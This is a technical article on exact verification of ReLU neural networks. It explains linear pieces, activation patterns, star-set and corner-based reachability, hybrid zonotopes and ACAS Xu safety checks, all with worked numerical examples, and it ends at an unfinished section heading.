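# Exact verification and exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks by splitting them into linear pieces

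## How a ReLU network divides its input space into linear pieces

A neural network is a function built from simple layers, with parameters learned from data. Developers usually check a network by running it on a set of test inputs. This leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked, and a network that does well on the test set can still give wrong outputs for nearby inputs. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about all the inputs in a region. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write such a statement as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. For example, X might contain every image within a small distance of a photograph, and Y every output that keeps the photograph's label. For a network that steers a machine, Y might be the commands that satisfy a safety limit.

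These questions have exact answers for ReLU networks, a very common kind of network whose layers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight parts, and a network of ReLUs is also piecewise linear. Its input space splits into finitely many polytopes (regions with flat sides), and on each polytope the network is an affine function, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Most questions about a single affine function on a single polytope are easy, but the whole network is harder to analyze because the number of polytopes can be exponential in the network's size.

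### Networks, activation patterns and pieces

A feed-forward ReLU network with L layers starts from the input vector, h_0 = x, and computes for each hidden layer l = 1, …, L−1

z_l = W_l h_{l−1} + b_l,  h_l = ReLU(z_l),

where ReLU acts on every coordinate separately. The last layer has no ReLU: f(x) = W_L h_{L−1} + b_L. The matrices W_l hold the weights and the vectors b_l the biases. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, with its input in z_l and its output in h_l.

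This also covers convolutional layers, the standard ones for images, because they are affine maps with many zero or repeated weights. It covers layers that take the larger of two numbers too, because max(s, t) = ReLU(s − t) + t. It does not cover curved functions such as the sigmoid, or the attention layers of language models, which multiply computed quantities by one another.

A hidden neuron is active at an input x if the value entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. In a network with N hidden neurons, the activation pattern of x is a string of N digits, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

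Now fix a pattern and ask which inputs produce it. In the first layer z_1 = W_1 x + b_1, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality: its entry of z_1 must be at least zero if the pattern has it active, and at most zero otherwise. Let Λ_1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron of the layer and a 0 for every inactive one. For inputs that satisfy the first layer's inequalities, h_1 = Λ_1 z_1, and the maximum has disappeared from the formula. The second layer therefore receives z_2 = W_2 Λ_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, which is again affine in x, and the pattern's conditions on the second layer are again linear inequalities. The same step works at every depth:

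z_l = A_l x + c_l, with A_1 = W_1, c_1 = b_1, A_l = W_l Λ_{l−1} A_{l−1}, c_l = W_l Λ_{l−1} c_{l−1} + b_l.

The pattern requires (A_l x + c_l)_j ≥ 0 for each active neuron j of layer l and (A_l x + c_l)_j ≤ 0 for each inactive one. These N inequalities in x define a polytope, which is a piece of the network if it is full-dimensional (an area in the plane, a volume in space). Finding the piece around a given input takes no search, because a single forward pass gives every A_l and c_l, as Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*.

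Because the inequalities use "≥" and "≤", neighbouring pieces share their border. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) notes that the two affine formulas agree wherever two regions overlap, because the network is continuous. Some patterns occur only on a thin set, such as a line in the plane, which lies entirely on the border of other pieces and does not count as a piece itself.

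The borders of first-layer neurons are straight lines in the plane and hyperplanes in general, while those of later-layer neurons can bend. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first neuron in the second layer has the input x2 − ReLU(x1), which changes sign along x2 = 0 where x1 is negative and along x2 = x1 where x1 is positive. Its border therefore bends at x1 = 0, where a first-layer neuron switches. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that a border can bend only where it meets the border of a neuron in an earlier layer. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates a case where three first-layer lines make seven regions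 and the border of one second-layer neuron forms a closed ring that cuts six of them in two.

### The affine map and its Jacobian

Carrying the recursion through to the last layer gives the network's formula on the piece, f(x) = A_L x + c_L. The matrix A_L is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Written out, it is

J = W_L·Λ_{L−1}·W_{L−1}···Λ_1·W_1.

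Each Λ sets the rows of inactive neurons to zero, so J sums the contributions of the paths that pass only through active neurons. J is constant inside each piece. The biases do not appear in J, but they help determine where the pieces lie. For a network with a single output, J is one row, the gradient. The derivative does not exist on a border between pieces with different Jacobians.

### An example with seven pieces

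Take the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

on the box [−1, 2]², where both inputs run from −1 to 2. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, with inputs x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1. In matrix form W_1 has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), b_1 = (0, 0, −1), W_2 = (1, 1, −2) and b_2 = 0.

At the input (1.5, −0.25), the three neurons receive 1.5, −0.25 and 0.25. The first and third are active and the second is inactive, so the pattern is 101. The Jacobian is then (1, 1, −2)·Λ_1·W_1 = (1, 0, −2)·W_1 = (−1, −2), and the formula on the piece is 2 − x1 − 2·x2. At (1.5, −0.25) this formula gives 1, as does the original definition.

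Three neurons allow eight patterns on paper, and seven of them occur:

| Pattern | Inequalities | Corners within the box | f on the piece | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) |
| 111 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | (1,0), (2,0), (2,2), (0,2), (0,1) | 2 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) |
| 100 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (0,−1), (2,−1), (1,0), (0,0) | x1 | (1, 0) |
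| 101 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | (1,0), (2,−1), (2,0) | 2 − x1 − 2·x2 | (−1, −2) |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (−1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (−1,2) | x2 | (0, 1) |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | (0,1), (0,2), (−1,2) | 2 − 2·x1 − x2 | (−2, −1) |
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (−1,−1), (0,−1), (0,0), (−1,0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The missing pattern is 001, with only the third neuron active. It would require x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, but two numbers that are at most zero cannot add up to one or more. At least one of the eight patterns had to be missing, because three lines cut a plane into at most seven parts. At the point (1, 0), where four pieces meet, all four formulas give 1, as continuity requires.

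The number of undecided neurons depends on the input region as well as the network. On the full box, each of the three neurons can have a positive or a negative input, so all three are undecided. On the smaller box [1, 2]², all three neurons have positive inputs throughout, so none is undecided and the network is the single affine function 2 − x1 − x2.

### Testing whether a pattern is feasible

In a network too large to inspect by eye, linear programming can determine whether a given pattern occurs. Linear programming is the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. To test a pattern, we give the solver the pattern's N inequalities and those that define the input region. The solver either finds a point that satisfies them all or proves that there is none.

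The test can be changed to detect only full-dimensional polytopes by finding the largest t such that every inequality holds with a margin of at least t (inequalities in which x does not appear need a separate check). If this t is positive, the polytope has an interior. For pattern 110 of the example network, the optimum is t = 1/3, at the point (1/3, 1/3). For 001 it is t = −1/3, so no point satisfies all the inequalities. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with rational weights, solving a series of linear programs gives the dimension of any pattern's region in polynomial time. Exact analysis therefore takes a lot of computation because there are many patterns to check, even though each check takes little.

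An infeasible pattern also has a short proof that it is infeasible. The three conditions for 001 can be written as x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and −x1 − x2 ≤ −1, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1. Whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the inequalities can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction like this one. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verification programs export these certificates as fractions, so that a separate checker can confirm them without rounding.

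The inequalities are one of two standard ways to write down a polytope. The half-space description is a system Cx ≤ d, while the vertex description lists the corners, and the polytope is the smallest convex set that contains them. The table gives both. Adding a condition to a half-space description takes one more row, while a vertex description makes it easy to apply an affine map to a bounded polytope, by mapping each corner. Converting between the two can take a lot of computation because one can be much longer than the other. For example, a cube in 10 dimensions has 20 sides and 1,024 corners. Half-space descriptions can also contain redundant conditions. In piece 000, the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 1 follows from the other two.

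### Pieces and maximal linear regions

The seven gradients in the table are all different, but different activation patterns can give the same affine map. The network of Stargalla and colleagues computes ReLU(x2 − ReLU(x1)) − x2. It has seven activation patterns, but two occur only on half-lines, so it has five pieces. The output is −x2 on three of these pieces, which adjoin one another. Merging them leaves three maximal linear regions, which are connected regions where a single affine formula holds and that cannot be enlarged without that formula failing.

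Hanin and Rolnick describe two ways that different pieces can belong to the same linear region. If a whole layer is inactive, differences between activation patterns in earlier layers do not affect the output. The maps on two neighbouring pieces may also coincide for special values of the weights. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for typical weights, most pieces lie in different linear regions. Much of the literature treats pieces and linear regions as the same thing. Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, and trace several small errors in published work to this confusion.

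Exact algorithms mostly work with patterns because each piece is convex and comes with its list of inequalities. A maximal linear region need not be convex. The merged region in the example contains (−1, −0.1) and (1, 0.9) but not their midpoint (0, 0.4), so no single system of linear inequalities describes it, and a linear program cannot take it as input. Splitting it into three pieces repeats some work but introduces no error.

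### Solving on each piece and combining

Nearly every exact method in this field finds the pieces that meet the input region, solves the problem on each piece, where the network is affine, and combines the results. How it combines them depends on the problem. The set of possible outputs is the union of the pieces' output sets, the distance to the nearest misclassified input is the smallest distance found on any piece, and the steepest slope is the largest slope on any piece.

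Finding the example network's highest output on its box is the simplest example of the recipe. An affine function on a bounded polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so we only need to evaluate each formula in the table at the corners in its row. In table order, the maxima are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The network's maximum is therefore 2, reached at (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

A faster method, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. On the box, the outputs of the first two neurons lie between 0 and 2 and that of the third between 0 and 3, so f lies between −6 and 4. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method ignores that the three neurons share their inputs. For example, f stays below 3 on the box, but the upper bound of 4 does not prove this.

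In verification, a method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite and correct verdict. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. Liu and colleagues call a method incomplete if it ever returns "unknown" or reports a violation where none exists, as happens when someone treats an overestimate of the outputs as the true set. For methods that compute a set or a number, the stronger term is "exact", which means that the result equals the true one. The maximum of 2 is exact in this sense. This definition assumes real arithmetic, but most software uses rounded numbers.

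## Computing the exact set of outputs with polytopes and star sets

The reachable set of an input region X is the set of all outputs that a network produces from inputs in X:

R(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

For a network with one output, such as the example network, the reachable set of a box is an interval. With several outputs, it is a usually nonconvex region of the output space. If we have the exact set, we can decide whether a safety property holds by checking whether the set contains any forbidden outputs.

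The computation can follow the layers. Start with R_0 = X and continue with

R_l = { ReLU(W_l h + b_l) : h ∈ R_{l−1} } for l = 1, …, L−1, and R_L = { W_L h + b_L : h ∈ R_{L−1} }.

The last set, R_L, is the reachable set. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) proved that if X is a finite union of polytopes, then so is every R_l. Liu and colleagues call the resulting method ExactReach in their survey.

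The proof needs only one layer and one polytope, because the image of a union is the union of the images. The affine map W_l h + b_l turns the polytope into another polytope S. What ReLU does to a point of S depends on the signs of its coordinates, so we cut S by sign pattern. For a pattern with diagonal matrix Λ, the matching part of S is

S_Λ = { z ∈ S : Λz ≥ 0, (I − Λ)z ≤ 0 }.

S_Λ is S with extra linear inequalities, so it is a polytope. On S_Λ, ReLU acts as the linear map z → Λz, so the image ΛS_Λ is also a polytope. The union of these images over all patterns is exactly ReLU(S), since every point of S lies in some S_Λ and every point of ΛS_Λ is the ReLU image of a point of S.

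With two neurons, ReLU leaves the part of S where both coordinates are positive unchanged, projects the parts in the two mixed quadrants onto the axes, and maps the part where both coordinates are negative to the origin. The result is typically a flat patch with line segments attached, so a single convex set is not enough to represent it. In the original paper, Xiang and colleagues include the projection Λz in their derivation but omit it from the final formula for mixed patterns, so an implementation of the printed formula would let negative values through.

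A layer of n neurons has 2^n sign patterns, so the number of polytopes can grow by a factor of 2^n at each layer. Xiang and colleagues ran their method on a randomly generated network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, using the cube [−1, 1]³ as the input set. The worst case for this network is 2^49, or about 560 trillion polytopes. The computation produced 20 after the first layer and only 1,250 by the end, because most sign patterns did not occur for any input. It took about 21 minutes on a personal computer. They also computed the outputs for 8,000 sample inputs and found all of them inside the computed set. This test could have shown that the set was missing some outputs, but not that it included extra ones, so the claim of exactness depends on the proof.

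### One neuron at a time

The layer-wise method loops over all 2^n sign patterns and tests each one, even if nearly all are empty. For a layer of 50 neurons, this is about 10^15 tests for every polytope that enters the layer. The loop is avoidable because the ReLU of neuron i changes only coordinate i. We can therefore apply the ReLUs of a layer one after another, in any order, and look at the range of z_i over the current polytope before doing anything:

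- If z_i is never negative, the neuron is active throughout and the polytope stays as it is.
- If z_i is never positive, the neuron is inactive throughout and the polytope is projected by setting coordinate i to zero.
- If z_i takes both signs, the neuron is undecided. The hyperplane z_i = 0 cuts the polytope in two, the positive part stays as it is, and the other part has its coordinate i set to zero.

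Only an undecided neuron adds polytopes, and it adds at most one for each polytope it cuts. The computation drops a combination of signs as soon as it becomes impossible, so later neurons don't split it further.

### Why half-space descriptions are awkward

Cutting a polytope described by half-spaces Ch ≤ d only adds a row to the description, but applying an affine map to it is difficult. If W is invertible, the image of the polytope under z = Wh + b is { z : CW⁻¹(z − b) ≤ d }. However, consecutive layers often have different widths, so W has no inverse, and the ReLU step multiplies by a diagonal matrix that is not invertible either, because some of its diagonal entries are zero.

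This problem already arises in the first layer of the example network, which maps the box [−1, 2]² to a flat parallelogram in three-dimensional space. A half-space description of this parallelogram needs the equation z3 = z1 + z2 − 1, which is not among the box's four inequalities. Maps to fewer dimensions are worse, because finding the inequalities of the image requires eliminating variables, and the number of inequalities can grow quickly. The usual workaround is to find the polytope's corners, map each one, and compute the inequalities of the result, but this is impractical when there are far more corners than sides.

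### Star sets

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this conversion by writing each polytope as a star set, or star for short. A star Θ = ⟨c, V, P⟩ consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns v_1, …, v_m are the basis vectors, and a predicate P, which is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α. It stands for the set

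{ c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m : Cα ≤ d }.

The terms "centre" and "basis vectors" are a little misleading, since the centre need not lie in the set and the basis vectors may be zero or linearly dependent. Every bounded polytope { x : Cx ≤ d } is a star with c = 0, the identity matrix as V, and the polytope's inequalities as the predicate.

Both operations that a ReLU network needs are short formulas. The affine map z = Wx + b turns the star into

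⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩.

This is a matrix multiplication, and the predicate does not change at all. Intersecting the star with a half-space Hx ≤ g gives

⟨c, V, P ∧ P′⟩, where P′ is the inequality (HV)α ≤ g − Hc.

Substituting x = c + Vα into Hx ≤ g gives a constraint on α, which adds one row to the predicate. The centre and the basis vectors stay the same.

If the input region is written as a star with c = 0 and V = I, then α is the network's input x and remains x through all the layers. On each piece, c + Vα is then the affine formula A_l x + c_l, except in the rows that the ReLUs have set to zero, and the predicate lists the inequalities that the pattern imposes on x. Each star in the exact computation therefore consists of a piece of the input space and the network's formula on that piece, so the method can return all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output as well as the output.

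Finding the bounds of a star requires solving linear programs. The lowest value of z_i, for example, is the minimum of c_i plus the i-th row of V times α, subject to Cα ≤ d. Testing whether a star is empty is also a linear program. These programs have only m variables, where m is the number of inputs, however wide the layer is.

### The layer algorithm

Tran and colleagues process a layer as follows, for each star that enters it:

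1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to c and V.
2. Solve linear programs for the lowest and highest input of each neuron. A neuron whose input is never negative needs no further work.
3. Go through the remaining neurons in turn. For an undecided neuron i, replace every current star ⟨c, V, P⟩ by the two stars ⟨c, V, P ∧ z_i ≥ 0⟩ and ⟨Mc, MV, P ∧ z_i ≤ 0⟩, where M is the identity matrix with a zero in place of its i-th diagonal entry. If the neuron is inactive throughout, apply M without splitting.
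4. Pass all the resulting stars to the next layer.

The final layer has only step 1. Stars do not interact, so separate processor cores can work on separate stars. In the paper's tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the star method was more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron method.

In the worst case, a network with N hidden neurons produces 2^N stars. Each star has at most N more inequalities than the input region, since each neuron adds at most one, and the number of variables never changes. Individual stars therefore stay manageable, and only their number can grow exponentially. Tran and colleagues remark that the number is usually much smaller than 2^N in practice.

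### The example network, star by star

For the example network on [−1, 2]², the initial star has c = (0, 0), V = I and the predicate −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 2. The first layer's affine map changes the centre to (0, 0, −1) and the rows of V to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but leaves the predicate unchanged.

The first neuron's input, α1, ranges from −1 to 2, so the neuron splits the star in two. The star with α1 ≥ 0 keeps the same V, and the star with α1 ≤ 0 has the first row of V set to zero. The second neuron's input takes both signs on each of these stars, so it splits each one again, giving four stars, one for each quadrant.

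The third neuron receives α1 + α2 − 1. Where α1 and α2 are both positive, this input runs from −1 to 3, and in the two mixed quadrants it runs from −2 to 1, so each of these three stars splits in two. Where both are negative, it runs from −3 to −1, so the neuron is inactive and the star stays whole. The total is 3·2 + 1 = 7 stars, one for each piece of the network.

The algorithm as published would produce eight stars. It computes each neuron's range once, when a star enters the layer, and over the whole box the third neuron's input runs from −3 to 3. The algorithm would therefore also split the star where both inputs are negative, creating an empty star for the infeasible pattern 001. The result is still exact because an empty star contributes no outputs, but later layers would process it unnecessarily. Recomputing the range before each split, or testing each new star for emptiness, eliminates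 the empty star.

As an example of the last step, take the star for pattern 101. Its centre is (0, 0, −1) and the rows of its V are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying by the output weights (1, 1, −2) gives the centre 2 and the single row (−1, −2), which is the formula 2 − α1 − 2·α2 for that piece. Two linear programs per star then give the range of outputs:

| Pattern | Centre | V | Outputs |
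|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 to 1 |
| 111 | 2 | (−1, −1) | −2 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 to 2 |
| 101 | 2 | (−1, −2) | 0 to 2 |
| 010 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 to 2 |
| 011 | 2 | (−2, −1) | 0 to 2 |
| 000 | 0 | (0, 0) | only 0 |

The union is [−2, 2], which is the exact reachable set. Only the star for 111 gives negative outputs, with the lowest at the corner (2, 2). Four of the stars have the same range. This is normal, because pieces that overlap at most on their borders can still map to the same outputs.

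Interval arithmetic gave the looser range [−6, 4] for the same box because it ignores that the neurons share their inputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2] for x between −1 and 1, although the difference is always 0. A star preserves these dependencies because all its coordinates are functions of the same α.

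Tran and colleagues also offer a star method that needs less computation and never splits. For an undecided neuron whose input z lies between l and u, it adds a variable h for the output and requires only h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These inequalities describe the triangle spanned by the two straight parts of the ReLU graph. On the example network, the method gives a single star with five variables, and its output range also happens to be [−2, 2]. However, the relaxed star contains input-output pairs that the network cannot produce. At the input (0, 0), for instance, it allows every output from −2 to 4/3, while the true output is 0.

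### Other piecewise-linear activations

The exact star method works for any activation function with finitely many linear pieces, not only ReLU. It splits the star at the points where the slope changes and applies the corresponding affine map to each part.

For leaky ReLU, which returns γt instead of 0 for negative t, the only change is that row i of c and V in the inactive star is multiplied by γ instead of 0. A function that equals t between −1 and 1 and is constant outside this interval produces up to three stars. In the two stars for the constant pieces, row i of V becomes zero and entry i of c becomes −1 or 1. N neurons with k linear pieces each can produce up to k^N stars.

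Max pooling, common in image networks, returns the largest of several values, often the four in a 2×2 window. With four values, the star splits into at most four stars, one for each candidate. The star in which z_1 is the largest gains the inequalities z_1 ≥ z_2, z_1 ≥ z_3 and z_1 ≥ z_4, and its output is row 1. Rewriting max pooling with ReLUs is also exact, but it takes three ReLUs and can produce eight patterns instead of four, because it distinguishes cases by comparisons between values that are not the maximum.

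No finite number of cuts makes a curved activation function such as the sigmoid affine on every piece, so star methods can only overapproximate the set of outputs.

### Storing corners and faces

A second family of exact methods works with the corners of the polytopes. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) gives one exact algorithm of this kind and two that over-approximate. Corners make two of the operations trivial. An affine map moves each corner separately, and a neuron's lowest and highest inputs are the smallest and largest values of z_i among the corners, so no linear program is needed.

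Splitting a polytope is harder because the cut creates new corners where the hyperplane z_i = 0 crosses an edge, and a list of corners does not show which pairs are joined by an edge. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) solves this by storing the face lattice, which records all the polytope's faces (corners, edges and so on up to the sides) and which faces contain which others. A face crosses the hyperplane if it has corners strictly on both sides of it.

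A more compact record keeps only the corners and the sides, or facets. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, introduced this representation for ReLU networks. It is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each facet, a column for each corner, and a 1 where the facet contains the corner. For the box of the example network it is:

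| Facet | (−1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To split along x1 = 0 for the first neuron, we find the edges whose ends have x1 of opposite signs. In the plane, two corners are the ends of an edge if they share a facet. The bottom edge, from (−1, −1) to (2, −1), crosses the line at (0, −1), and the top edge crosses it at (0, 2). These two points become corners of both halves. In a d-dimensional polytope where exactly d facets meet at each corner, two corners are the ends of an edge if they share d − 1 facets.

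Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, point out that an affine map changes only the coordinates of the corners, not the table. This holds even when the map flattens the polytope, if we take the table to describe the piece in the input space and the coordinates to be the values its corners take in the current layer. Each output set therefore stays linked to the inputs that produce it, as a star does.

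The number of corners limits these methods. A box over m inputs has 2^m corners, so a network with five inputs starts with only 32. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image can vary, the box has 2^784 corners, while a star describes the same box with 1,568 inequalities. Corner-based methods therefore suit networks with few inputs, such as controllers that receive a handful of measurements.

Like the star method, they still produce one output set for every piece. Storing all these sets is unnecessary when the aim is only to find unsafe outputs. Yang and colleagues follow one set to the end of the network before starting another, and use a quick over-approximation to discard sets that cannot become unsafe. In their experiments, this cut running time by a factor of five and memory use by a factor of two compared with a fully exact analysis.

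### Hybrid zonotopes

Stars and corner-based methods both store the reachable set as an explicit list of polytopes. A hybrid zonotope can represent the whole union in one object whose size grows in proportion to the number of neurons. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, define the hybrid version as

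Z = { c + Gξ + Hβ : ξ_i ∈ [−1, 1], β_j ∈ {−1, 1}, Aξ + Bβ = b }

The letters here differ slightly from the original notation. Fixing the binary variables β leaves an ordinary bounded polytope, so one hybrid zonotope with k binary variables can describe up to 2^k polytopes.

One binary variable is enough for the two straight parts of a ReLU. For a neuron with input z between −a and a, and output h = ReLU(z), we can write

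z = (a/2)(ξ1 − ξ2), h = (a/2)(1 + ξ1), with ξ1 + ξ3 − β = −1 and ξ2 + ξ4 + β = −1.

The formulas describe the ReLU graph exactly. If β = 1, the second equation reads ξ2 + ξ4 = −2, which forces ξ2 = −1. Then z = h, and this common value ranges from 0 to a as ξ1 varies. If β = −1, the first equation similarly forces ξ1 = −1, so h = 0, and z ranges from −a to 0 as ξ2 varies.

To represent a network, we combine the input region with one such graph for each hidden neuron and add the equations that connect each layer to the next. The result is a hybrid zonotope that represents the output set exactly. This was already known, and *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds on it. The example network needs 14 continuous variables, 3 binary variables and 9 equations. Seven of the eight settings of the binary variables have solutions, and these correspond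 to the seven stars.

Building the set this way postpones much of the work until the set is used. Finding the largest output, or testing whether the set touches a forbidden region, requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only certain discrete values. Solvers search through the settings of the binary variables by fixing some of them, letting the others range over the whole interval [−1, 1], and solving the resulting linear program for a bound. If the bound is no better than a solution already found, the solver discards every setting in that branch. This can take much less work than listing every star, but the number of steps is still exponential in the worst case.

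How early the solver can discard a branch depends on the relaxed set, in which every binary variable ranges over [−1, 1]. Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, call a hybrid zonotope sharp if this relaxed set is the smallest convex set that contains the true one. The encoding of a single ReLU above is sharp, since relaxing β gives exactly the triangle from the star relaxation. But combining neurons can produce a set that is not sharp. If we encode all three neurons of the example network with a = 3, the relaxed set allows an output of 3.5, at x1 = x2 = 0.5, while the true maximum is 2. If we instead use each neuron's own range, as in the single-star computation, the relaxed maximum falls to 2. Glunt and colleagues also give set operations that preserve sharpness and a procedure for making a hybrid zonotope sharp, and use the procedure to find the convex hull of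 a level set of a small ReLU network.

Recent work mostly treats exact hybrid zonotopes as one end of a range from exact to approximate methods. Zhang and Xu note that earlier hybrid-zonotope methods scale poorly to large networks. Their method rewrites convolutional and pooling layers as fully connected ones, then reduces the number of neurons with a bounded error. The resulting set contains the true reachable set, and equals it if the reduction is skipped.

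*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar trade-off neuron by neuron. The size of its exact sets grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons. The method scores each undecided neuron by how much it is likely to affect the tightness of the result. It keeps the exact ReLU graph, with its binary variable, for a chosen number of the highest-scoring neurons and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. Relaxing all of them would avoid binary variables, but the resulting sets tend to be too loose to be useful.

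## Proving or refuting a safety property from the exact output set

A safety property rules out certain outputs. Let X be the input region and U the set of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on X exactly when its reachable set contains no unsafe output:

R(X) ∩ U = ∅.

If we have the reachable set as a list of stars, we can check this condition one star at a time. Suppose U is the polytope { y : Hy ≤ g }. A star ⟨c, V, P⟩ contains an unsafe output exactly when some α satisfies both the predicate P and

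(HV)α ≤ g − Hc.

To check a star for unsafe outputs, the verifier applies the half-space intersection from the star-set algorithm and tests whether the result is empty, which takes one linear program. If no star contains an unsafe output, the property holds.

Some unsafe sets consist of several polytopes. For instance, when a classifier must choose class 1, an output is unsafe if any other class scores at least as high. Each other class defines one unsafe half-space, and we test every star against each half-space.

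### Tracing violations back to the inputs

If α is the network's input x, the inequalities of an unsafe star describe inputs as well as outputs. The inputs in star i that lead to an unsafe output are

{ x : x satisfies P_i and (HV_i)x ≤ g − Hc_i },

which is a polytope. The union of these polytopes over all stars is the complete set of counterexamples. It misses none, because every input in X belongs to some star, and it contains no false ones, because each star's formula is the network's true formula for the inputs in that star.

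For the example network on [−1, 2]², the property f > −1 has the unsafe set { y : y ≤ −1 }. Six of the seven stars produce no negative outputs, so their linear programs are infeasible. The star for pattern 111 has the formula 2 − α1 − α2, which is at most −1 exactly when α1 + α2 ≥ 3. Together with α1 ≤ 2 and α2 ≤ 2, this leaves the triangle with corners (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The property fails at every point of this triangle and nowhere else in the box.

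The triangle covers 1/18 of the box, so random testing would soon find a violation. The weaker property f > −1.9 is only just false. It fails on a triangle that covers 1/1,800 of the box, and a thousand random inputs would miss it more often than not. The star computation takes the same seven linear programs in both cases.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most experiments with exact safety verification use the networks of ACAS Xu, a flight-tested system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to prevent midair collisions. According to Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, the system was originally designed as a 2 GB lookup table from situations to advisories. To save memory, its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up 3 MB. The networks only approximate the table, so someone has to check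 that the advisories are still sensible.

Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 in total. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong right turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Two further quantities determine which of the 45 networks is in use, and the two numbers in a network's name, such as 2-8, correspond to them.

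The benchmark has ten properties. Property 3, for example, requires a turn advisory when the aircraft approach each other head-on, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The unsafe outputs form a single polytope defined by four inequalities, each comparing the "clear of conflict" score with one of the other scores. Researchers usually check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for 180 instances, and each of the other six on one network.

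### Exact stars against Reluplex

Reluplex, the first verifier for these networks, answers one yes/no question per run. It took between seconds and days per instance and left some unsolved. Tran and colleagues compared it with the exact star method on 17 instances. Running on 90 processor cores, the star method was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex, which cannot use multiple cores. The speedup ranged from 4 times for property 1 on network 1-1 to 62 times for property 2 on network 5-1.

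The difference in hardware probably explains most of this advantage. For property 3 on network 2-8, Reluplex took 653 seconds. The star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten and 31 seconds on ninety. On equal hardware it was therefore slightly slower in this case, although it computed the whole reachable set while Reluplex returned only a verdict. The experiment does show that the star method parallelizes well, at least up to about ten cores.

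The paper lists property 2 as true for all five networks on which it was tested, but Bak and colleagues later found violations on the same five networks, and the other tools they ran gave consistent results. Neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is that the two teams encoded property 2 differently. An exact method only settles the property as encoded, so an encoding mistake can lead to a wrong verdict on the intended property even if the computation is correct.

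### Making the enumeration faster

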